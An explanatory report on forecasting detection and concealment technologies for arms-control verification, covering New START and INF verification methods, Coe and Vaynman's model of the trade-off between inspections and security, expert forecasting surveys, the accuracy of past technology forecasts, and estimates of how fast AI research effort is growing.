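# Forecasting dual-use technologies relevant to arms-control verification

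## What arms-control verification is and why its technology must be forecast

In arms control, states agree to limit the development, production, deployment or use of certain weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons. A series of treaties between Washington and Moscow capped long-range nuclear weapons but left each side with many. The parties are usually rivals, so each wants evidence that the other is complying.

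Monitoring means collecting evidence from sensors, satellites, records or inspectors, and verification means judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping the agreement. A state can monitor its rival closely and still be unable to judge whether it is complying, as the United States found in the last years of its nuclear treaty with Russia.

Methods of monitoring and evasion both keep changing, so anyone who drafts an agreement to last ten or fifteen years is relying on uncertain predictions about technology that does not exist yet. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that will produce this technology.

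### How states check one another

New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026, combined most of the available verification methods. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in all. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, describes how the parties checked those numbers. They exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes, and inspected each other's nuclear bases at short notice, up to 18 times a year according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. They also promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors.

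A declaration proves little by itself, but it is useful because other verification methods can contradict it. If a state declares forty missiles at a base and a satellite image or an inspector's count shows forty-six, the state has to explain the discrepancy.

Sensors can detect differences that photographs and visual inspection cannot. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to show that good verification rests on a physical measurement that experts on both sides can check.

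### How much doubt is acceptable

No mix of these methods gives certainty, so someone has to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both figures were political judgements about tolerable uncertainty and that neither came from a seismologist.

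A few quantities make such judgements easier to argue about. Suppose a treaty bans a type of mobile missile, and one party surveys the other's territory by satellite once a month. Each survey has a 20% chance of finding a hidden base with ten launchers, independently of earlier surveys.

The detection probability is the chance of finding a given violation within a given time. In this example, it is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%, over a year. The detection threshold is the smallest forbidden activity that the system finds with a stated probability. If smaller bases escape detection more often, the threshold in this example is ten launchers, at 93% over a year.

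The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags as suspect. Suppose the territory also holds 400 ordinary truck depots, and the analysts wrongly flag 5% of them in a year. That would produce 20 false alarms and at most one true alarm. Inspectors who followed up every alarm would spend nearly all their visits at ordinary truck depots, and the host country would soon lose patience with the inspections.

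Timely detection means detection early enough for other parties to respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage. If the violator needs six months to gain that advantage and its rival needs three months to respond, only the first three surveys count. The chance of timely detection is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with the same satellites' 93% chance of detecting the violation over the full year.

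Breakout is a move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability. A state might keep its deployed warheads under a treaty's cap, hold spares in storage, and later load them onto missiles that have room for more. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, told senators in February 2026 that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load stored warheads if the United States began to expand its deployed force.

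### Access that reassures and access that exposes

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states may refuse monitoring because it can expose their military weaknesses. They think the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can always make its compliance visible by admitting the other side's inspectors. But an inspection that shows a base to be free of banned missiles may also show how best to attack it. A workable agreement has to allow enough access to confirm compliance without endangering the inspected state, and sometimes no level of access does both.

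Their model makes the argument exact. One state may arm in secret while the other watches. An agreement that relies on the watcher's own intelligence can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides gain together from having an agreement. W is the cheater's expected payoff once armed, and V is its expected payoff if caught and punished. k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight both sides put on the next period relative to this one. The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

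In an invented example, the whole dispute is worth 20. An arms race would destroy 3 of that, leaving 9 for the watcher and 8 for the potential cheat, who would hold 14 if it armed first. With k at 0.2 and δ at 0.95, if the chance of quick success, λ, is 0.2, the agreement can hold as long as the detection probability, τ, is at least 0.16. Doubling λ to 0.4 more than triples that minimum, to 0.55.

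If the watcher cannot reach 0.55 from outside, the other side can admit inspectors. But inspectors also gather information that would help the watcher in a conflict, so the model includes a second condition. With the same numbers and λ at 0.4, this condition fails once inspections raise the watcher's expected value from conflict above about 9.8. The two sides' alternatives to the agreement are then worth more in total than the agreement itself, so no deal can satisfy both, however well the inspections detect cheating.

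Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was backing plots to overthrow him. US officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the 2003 war followed.

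Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies could easily spot them. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Verifying limits on those forces would have required inspections, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

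Negotiators can sometimes limit how much inspections reveal, as they did in the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections of any site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The eventual treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one production plant, they used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of the permitted ones.

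The trade-off clearly mattered in the settings Coe and Vaynman studied, which they chose for variety and whose arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off rules out the intrusive checks that would satisfy them. Their own INF evidence complicates this answer. Soviet leaders came to believe that their military opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, which suggests that a government's judgment of the security risk depends partly on who assesses it. The model also leaves out false alarms, which occur in practice, as Iraq showed. Its monitoring side can miss cheating but never suspects an innocent party.

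### Why the technology needs a forecast

Almost everything in this account depends on technology, which changes during and after negotiations. In 1964 a proposed US-Soviet freeze on strategic weapons failed. A few years later the similar SALT I talks succeeded, and Coe and Vaynman credit the difference to satellite surveillance, which had become good enough for each side to check the other without entering its territory. New technology can also make verification harder. INF-range missiles were smaller than the silo-based missiles of earlier agreements and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites alone were no longer enough to monitor them. In general, monitoring has to become more intrusive as a weapon becomes smaller, quicker to make, easier to spread over many sites or harder to tell from civilian equipment.

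Detection technology makes a forbidden activity easier to observe or prove, while concealment technology makes it harder to observe. Concealment technology in this sense includes anything that lets a violator finish sooner. In the satellite example, suppose that better manufacturing cuts the violator's six months to four. Its rival still needs three months to respond, so only one survey now comes early enough to help, and the chance of timely detection falls from 49% to 20% even though the violator is no better at hiding. If better image analysis also doubles each survey's chance of success to 40%, the chance of timely detection recovers only to 40%, still below the original 49%. A forecaster who correctly predicted only the improvement in image analysis would therefore have misjudged the treaty's prospects.

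Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, with both civilian and military applications, so states that want to limit the military uses hesitate to lose the civilian ones. In verification, the term also describes technology that can serve both detection and concealment, and the same research often advances both. For example, software that finds launchers in satellite pictures also shows their owner which ones are easy to find. Daley adds that better AI analysis helps a watcher detect violations but also lets it infer more secrets from the same access, so a state might reasonably offer less access as the analysis improves.

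Negotiators cannot wait for the technology to settle, and it can change during the life of a treaty. New START ran for fifteen years. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that some agreements succeed only until changes in technology or politics cause them to collapse. It also lists the difficulty of anticipating how a technology will evolve as an obstacle to regulating it. Drafters can include clauses that allow for new methods later, but they still need some idea of which methods are coming, and when.

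### Arms control in December 2026

No treaty now limits US or Russian strategic nuclear forces. The two countries halted New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia rejected US efforts to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Moscow said it would respect the numerical limits. According to NTI's summary of its annual reports, the State Department then found that the United States had detected no Russian breakout but could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, because it had no inspectors on Russian bases.

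The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits informally for another year, but Washington never formally replied; President Donald Trump wanted a "modernized" treaty instead, Liang reports. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, but neither side has inspectors in place to check.

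Trump would also like China to take part. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile in the low 600s and expects it to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In his own remarks, President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts first, which is a small sign of movement.

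The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties and commits most of them not to acquire nuclear weapons, remains in force. Its parties review it about every five years, and the review conference that closed on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The main obstacle was a sentence about Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). AI came up mainly as a danger inside nuclear command systems. The first draft, of 6 May, called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times, and several delegations thought it too weak on AI (Arms Control Association, *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, 2026). On 21 May the conference president circulated a text that replaced the human-control language with a generic reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, as Hassan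 Elbahtimy found by comparing the drafts in *One Day To Go* (2026). The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms that the final draft also lacked the human-control passage.

Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that Russia objected to the passage as unnecessary, despite broad support for it from the Non-Aligned Movement, Switzerland, South Korea and others. They suspect that the nuclear-armed states in general are saving the issue as a bargaining chip. Russia is the only objector they name, although Flatoff and Kimball say the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft. The United States, Britain and France also called at the conference for better means of detecting nuclear tests of any yield, which amounts to asking for a lower detection threshold.

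Proposals for verified limits on AI itself are at an earlier stage. Trump said in November that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Daley examines a more specific idea, a US-Chinese agreement under which each side would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. Data centres and their power supplies are large and visible, which makes monitoring easier. But he expects such an agreement to appeal only if neither country thinks a small lead could become a lasting monopoly, since a country in the lead that did think so would have no reason to give warning. Fujimoto and Benz add that nobody has an equivalent of the INF neutron detector that could convince experts on both sides of what harm an AI system might do, and that the technology may have moved on by the time negotiators finish.

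## Writing the forecast questions and collecting expert answers

If a negotiator asks an expert, "Will AI help inspectors?", nobody could later show that the answer was wrong, because the question has no deadline and any use of AI, however trivial, could count as help. A forecaster has to replace it with narrower questions whose answers a neutral judge could score on a known date.

### Turning one vague question into several

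Suppose a treaty bans a type of mobile missile and the tool under discussion is software that searches satellite images for hidden launchers. The negotiator's question then divides into the following parts.

| What the forecaster wants to know | A question that a judge could mark | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the capability exist? | By the end of 2030, will any software pass a blind test by flagging at least 90% of sites with launchers and at most 0.1% of sites without them? | Probability |
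| Does anyone use it? | By the end of 2032, will a government or inspectorate confirm that it uses such software routinely? | Probability |
| Do treaty parties accept its evidence? | By the end of 2035, will the parties to a missile treaty agree in writing that a flag from such software can justify an inspection? | Probability |
| What does defeating it cost? | At the end of 2032, how much would an independent panel say a state must spend per site to cut the detection rate from 90% to 50%? | Best estimate and 90% range |

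Every question specifies a date, because software that arrives in 2040 cannot help monitor a treaty that expires in 2036. Asking for the probability of the same event by several dates takes the expert little extra time and shows how quickly they expect that probability to rise.

Asking the questions separately keeps an expert's confidence in the software from raising their forecast of its political acceptance. Suppose an expert gives a 70% chance that the software passes its test on time. If it does, the expert sees a 60% chance that an inspectorate is using it by 2032, and if that happens too, a 30% chance that treaty parties accept its evidence by 2035. The chance that all three happen on schedule is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 13%. The same expert could honestly have told the negotiator that AI would probably help inspectors, but that answer would have left out this low estimate.

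The question set should include the cost of defeating the tool because the owners of test sites usually aren't trying to fool the software. If a violator could cheaply halve the detection rate, the 90% figure would hold only until the violator did so.

Probabilities also let the forecaster score each expert's accuracy. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An expert who said 70% scores 0.09 if the software passes and 0.49 if it fails. Answering 50% to every question gives an average of 0.25, so an expert with a higher average would have done better to answer 50% each time.

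### Why false alarms belong in the question

The capability question in the table sets a detection rate and also limits false alarms, because inspectors could otherwise spend most of their visits on compliant sites. If two of 1,000 sites hide a violation, software that flags 90% of sites with violations and 5% of compliant sites will flag, on average, 1.8 sites with violations and 49.9 compliant ones. Of these roughly 52 flagged sites, 3.5% would have a violation. At New START's pace of 18 inspections a year, inspectors would need almost three years to visit them all.

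| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 52 | 3.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 52 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 12 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 3 | 64% |

Perfect detection would help very little, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about three flagged sites, most of them in violation. An expert who forecasts only that the software will become more sensitive therefore gives the negotiator very little useful information.

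The result also depends on the number of violating sites. With 20 instead of two, 27% of the sites flagged at the 5% false-alarm rate would be in violation. Alarms are least reliable when nearly every site complies, as negotiators want.

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by checking each flagged site with another method. Suppose they use radar that also detects 90% of guilty sites and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If the radar's errors are independent of the software's, about four sites remain on the list and 39% of them are guilty, although the chance of catching any one violator falls to 81%. If both methods wrongly flag the same truck depots, the radar check removes few of the false alarms. So the forecaster should ask experts how often the two methods will make the same errors.

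The blind test also has to be large. Software that wrongly flags 0.3% of innocent sites would still have a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without an error. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 innocent sites with no false alarms, and showing that the detection rate is at least 90% would take 29 guilty sites with no misses. If the question doesn't specify the size of the test, people may later disagree about whether the software passed.

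### Surveys of emerging technology

*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn 2022) reports a survey that IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, ran in autumn 2021. Thirty experts each assessed at least five of twelve military technologies, which included four uses of AI, hypersonic missiles and synthetic biology. They rated how mature each technology was in the United States, Russia and China, and how mature it would be in 2030 and 2040. They used technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that runs from an observed basic principle to a system proven in operation. They then scored each technology's possible effects on nuclear arms races, crises and humanitarian principles, mostly from 0 to 5. Only two of the 54 questions about each technology dealt directly with verification and monitoring, one on how far the technology could help them and one on how far it could harm them.

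The experts expected all twelve technologies to be deployable in all three countries by 2040, but only half of them by 2030. For almost every technology, they disagreed more about the present than about the future, which is a reason to treat the forecasts with suspicion. They were unanimous about AI for cyber operations in both 2030 and 2040. Favaro and colleagues suspect that their choice of 2040 as an end point anchored the answers. The scale may also have contributed, since it stops at nine and optimistic answers cluster at the top.

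Experts had mixed views on verification. They thought AI tools for surveillance and intelligence analysis might improve monitoring, but worried about misinterpretation and deception. One suggested that these tools could make arms control seem less important, because a state might learn more about its rival with them than through formal cooperation.

Some of these answers will be hard to grade for accuracy. The instructions tied the readiness scale to adoption by a country's armed forces, so one number combines whether a system exists with whether armed forces use it. Nobody can later show that a score of 3 out of 5 for helping verification was wrong. The survey did not include a question about false-alarm rates. All 30 experts came from Western Europe and North America, so they could only guess what evidence the Russian or Chinese government would accept.

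*Mapping the Influence of Disruptive Technologies on Future Arms Control Agreements* (Spedding, 2024), a study for the London think tank BASIC, covers 22 trends in AI, materials, manufacturing and computing, and avoids dates where possible. Spedding asked whether and how each trend could change nuclear weapons, the monitoring and verification of agreements, or the conditions in which states negotiate. He also asked whether it would speed up or hold back the other trends, and whether it amounted to a "step-change". He rated each trend's influence at its potential peak and checked the results with technical experts from outside nuclear policy.

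Only four of the 22 trends were found to directly influence monitoring and verification: metamaterials (materials whose internal structure gives them unusual properties), digital twins (detailed computer models of physical objects), 3D printing and autonomous nuclear reactors. AI analysis of satellite images or inspection records is not on that list. Eleven trends influenced the conditions for negotiation, including AI-generated media and autonomous cyber operations. The experts expected few step-changes that would directly alter nuclear weapons, and Spedding concluded that steady monitoring of technology should leave few strategic surprises.

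He avoided dates because the trends depend so closely on one another that timelines would keep changing. He listed indicators to watch instead, because he thought knowing how far a technology has come is more useful than estimating when it will matter. That is reasonable for a general overview, but a negotiator choosing between a ten-year and a fifteen-year treaty needs dates. A forecaster can combine the two approaches by tying the date to an indicator. For example, the forecaster can ask how likely an inspectorate is to adopt the launcher software within two years after it passes its blind test, whenever that happens.

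Both studies began with a list of technologies, and the experts could say little about anything missing from it. This is the main argument for using futures research, the systematic study of possible developments, in verification. The next useful sensor, or way to defeat one, may come from a field that verification specialists do not follow. Futures researchers search the scientific literature beyond the usual fields and use publication and citation statistics to spot growing topics, although those statistics only describe past work. They also use text-mining software to find unexpected connections on the web, and run structured games in which people from different professions argue about how a new technology would be used. These methods can suggest what to ask about, but someone still has to estimate how likely each answer is.

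### Choosing and checking the forecasters

Experts are often too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% confidence ranges on questions about AI, such as how an AI system would rank in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges for that question were so narrow and scattered that no more than half could contain the right answer, and he saw the same overconfidence on every question. Overconfidence matters most for questions about the cost of defeating a tool, which experts answer with a range. A forecaster can include some practice questions that will be resolved within months, check how often each expert's ranges contain the right answer, and widen that expert's later ranges to match.

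AI systems can now supply forecasts too. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the 0.26-point margin could easily be due to chance.

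A forecaster can therefore put hundreds of narrow questions to good AI forecasters at little cost. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still uncertain how well their skill carries over to less traditional questions, including conditional ones. Much of a verification forecast consists of conditional questions, such as whether an inspectorate will use the software if it works and, if so, whether the other side will accept the result.

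### How old forecasts of military technology turned out

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) evaluated 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the technology of 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army shared the scoring, rating each forecast from 0 (untrue) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast scored 1 if, in any technologically developed country, the predicted system had passed its qualifying tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use.

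The average mark was 0.76. Of the forecasts, 81% were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still attracting investment. Forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Favaro and colleagues cite this result the wrong way round, as if physical technologies had been easier to forecast. An earlier review by Albright, which Kott and Perconti summarise, also found that forecasts about information technologies were more accurate. Of the forecasts it examined, made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80% of those on computers and communications proved correct, against less than half in other fields. Albright attributed this to the steady trends that computing already showed in capability and cost.

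Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, meaning that the predicted sensors mostly existed somewhere. The score does not measure how many false alarms they produced or whether a rival government would have believed them, which both matter for verification. The study left out nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, along with technologies too sensitive for assessors to judge from open sources. It removed the hedges from forecasts, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". Some forecasts were easy, such as the one that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield, and the study did not compare them with a simple rival forecast. It also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation.

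A book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution supplied more of the 81 forecasts than any other source, so his review of his own record is not independent evidence, but it is still useful because he used a stricter standard. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) graded 29 technologies by how much they had improved what armed forces could do. "Moderate" meant improvements of up to a couple of tens of per cent, "high" meant roughly 50% to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they could not attempt before. In 2000 he had predicted revolutionary progress in two technologies, high progress in eight and moderate progress in 19.

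Looking back, O'Hanlon left 19 of his 29 grades unchanged. All eight of his "high" forecasts were wrong, since robotics had progressed more than he expected and the other seven technologies had progressed less. He also raised radar and missiles from moderate to high. In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) judges his estimates "mostly correct". Yet by his own revised grades, 24 of the 29 technologies made only moderate progress, so predicting moderate progress for all of them would have been right 24 times, compared with his 19. That approach would, however, have missed the revolution in computing, which he predicted and which mattered more than most of the others put together.

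Chemical and biological sensors were among the technologies that disappointed O'Hanlon. In 2018 most detectors in the field still tested for one agent at a time, and many were slow and unwieldy. Kott and Perconti had excluded those sensors, which helps explain why sensing scored 0.95 in their study while O'Hanlon thought his sensor forecasts too optimistic. The standards also differed, since Kott and Perconti gave full marks for a working system in one country, even if it had not changed what soldiers could detect.

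O'Hanlon found it hardest to predict how technologies would combine and how organisations would respond to them. He foresaw much better computers, but not how vulnerable armed forces would make themselves to cyberattack by relying on them. Forecasters would make the same mistake in verification if they predicted a better sensor network without considering how a violator might interfere with its data.

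A 2013 study by Fye and coworkers, which Kott and Perconti also summarise, found a much lower success rate. Only 14% of technology forecasts that looked 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38% to 39% of shorter ones. To count as a success, the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2026 for 2046 would succeed only if the event came between 2040 and 2052. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to the deadline, which probably accounts for a good part of the gap between 14% and 76%. A negotiator asking whether a sensor will exist by the end of a long treaty can take some reassurance from the higher figure, but the lower one is a better guide to whether it will arrive in a particular year.

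### How recent forecasts of AI turned out

If AI does more of the research, errors in AI forecasts will lead to errors in forecasts of inspection technology. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

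Some of the misses were large. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

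Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he misread low scores. Under steady exponential progress, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a technology can look stuck shortly before it becomes useful. Forecasters could make the same mistake with a detection tool in early development.

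Other scorings are less lopsided. The research group Epoch AI found that the median answers in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, for example, and the result was 40.7%, although they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a prominent and detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%.

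Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far, even though AI capabilities improved faster than they expected. O'Hanlon's sensors also fell short between development and field use. A forecaster could reasonably bring forward the date when the launcher software passes its test and leave the dates for use and acceptance unchanged. The correction should be modest, because 18 months is a short record and many of the misses share one cause, the faster trend after 2024, which makes them weaker evidence than separate mistakes would be.

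### Rare, secret and treaty-dependent technologies

Track records are least useful for judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose one expert gives each of ten unrelated routes to breakout a 2% chance of success over the life of a treaty, and another gives each of them 10%. The chance that none succeeds is 82% if the lower estimate is right and 35% if the higher one is. Seeing all ten fail would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 2.3 to 1, even though the estimates differ fivefold and the evidence took the whole life of the treaty to collect.

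Secrecy can also lead the judge to record the wrong outcome. If a state finds a good way to hide launchers and nobody notices, the judge will record that no such method exists, and the best scores will go to the experts who predicted this. Detection tools can stay secret too, because an intelligence service gains little by telling its targets what it can see. Governments could ask a panel with security clearance to judge a separate set of questions, although the panel would account only for their own secret technologies and would still miss those of their rivals.

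Acceptance by treaty parties is the hardest part to score. Kott and Perconti did not require the top readiness level, which means proof in real missions, because opportunities for missions depend on politics. They recommended forecasting politics and technology separately. That makes the technical forecasts easier to score, but whether a verification tool is used still depends on politics. If no missile treaty exists in 2035, a forecast conditional on Washington and Moscow signing one will never be scored.

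The forecaster can at least add related questions that will have answers. Will American and Russian technicians test the launcher software together by 2029? Will inspectors under an existing agreement, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, start to use automated image analysis as grounds for a visit? An expert who does well on these deserves some trust on questions about a future missile treaty, but less than the score alone would justify, because rivals may accept a method in a joint exercise and still reject it when its results indicate that one of them is cheating.

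## Estimating how much research AI systems do

Software that finds hidden missile launchers will probably arrive sooner if AI systems do much of the research behind it. To predict how much sooner, a forecaster needs to know how much research AI already does and how fast that amount is growing. Nobody can observe this directly, so estimates start from the computing power available to run AI, which indicates how much thinking AI could do; from AI companies' internal records, which show how much faster one kind of research is going; or from counts of published papers, which show how much scientists write.

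AI research effort is the research that AI systems contribute, measured as the number of human researchers needed to match it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, specify that these are remote researchers, who can think, read and program but cannot handle equipment. This measure suits an AI company, whose experiments run on computers, better than a laboratory that builds neutron detectors, where much of the work happens at a bench.

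More research effort does not always produce proportionately more progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes three steps from AI capability to research progress. More capable AI supplies more research labour, this labour combines with computing power for experiments to make up total research effort, and total effort produces progress. Extra labour can be wasted, for instance when researchers have more ideas than their equipment can test.

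### Extrapolating from computing power

MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two trends to estimate how fast AI research effort could grow. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls to about a tenth of its previous level each year. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. Together the trends could support 25 times as many AI researchers of the same quality each year (2.5 × 10), while human research effort grows about 4% a year.

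Assume that AI effort starts at 1% of human effort. If AI effort grows 25-fold a year and human effort grows 4%, the ratio of AI to human effort grows by a factor of 25 ÷ 1.04, or about 24, each year. AI effort then matches human effort after ln 100 ÷ ln 24, or about 1.4 years, when total effort has only about doubled. If each side's effort at that point is counted as 1 unit, a year later humans supply 1.04 units and AI supplies 25, so the total has risen from 2 to about 26, a 13-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their claim that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade on this late, steep rise.

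They think 25 is probably too low because it is calculated as if companies used every improvement to run more copies of the same AI researcher, when they could run fewer, smarter ones. Counting a further threefold yearly gain from techniques applied after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, would raise the figure to 75. But they expect effective training compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) to grow about fivefold a year on average over the coming decade, down from more than tenfold. If running costs followed the same path, the 25 would fall to 12.5.

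A forecaster can repeat the calculation as new estimates of the two trends appear, but has to check what each estimate includes. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Suppose also that the world's capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grows 4.6-fold a year, largely because of newer chips.

Multiplying 13 by 4.6 to get 60 counts better hardware twice, because a new chip that runs more agents for the same money both raises the world's capacity and lowers the cost of each task. If better chips accounted for a factor of 1.5 in the 13-fold yearly fall in cost, more efficient models would account for the remaining factor of 8.7, and AI effort would grow 40-fold a year (8.7 × 4.6). If chips accounted for a factor of 2.5, it would grow 24-fold. Prices also change with competition and profit margins,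 which don't affect how many agents a chip can run. MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold figure has some of the same weakness because it rests partly on prices, although they support it with a separate argument from training efficiency.

The table applies several growth rates to the same calculation.

| Yearly growth in AI effort | Assumption | Years to parity, starting at 0.1% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Growth in total effort in the year after parity |
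|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 times | Chips improve, models get no more efficient | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 12.5 times | Efficiency gains slow by half | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 6.8 times |
| 25 times | MacAskill and Moorhouse's main case | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 13 times |
| 75 times | Their higher case | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 38 times |

If AI capacity grows 25-fold a year, a tenfold error in the starting point shifts the date of parity by less than nine months. Even in the slowest row, AI reaches parity within five years, well inside the life of a treaty like New START. But every row assumes that a constant share of AI capacity goes to research, while in practice paying customers compete for it. The calculation also assumes that AI can do everything a remote researcher does. If AI cannot choose good research directions, running more copies will not fix that, and computing trends alone cannot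 show whether AI has this ability.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Companies that build AI can see whether their own research has sped up, but they seldom let outsiders check. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did so in the autumn of 2026, when it opened its records to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

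The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for just over 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

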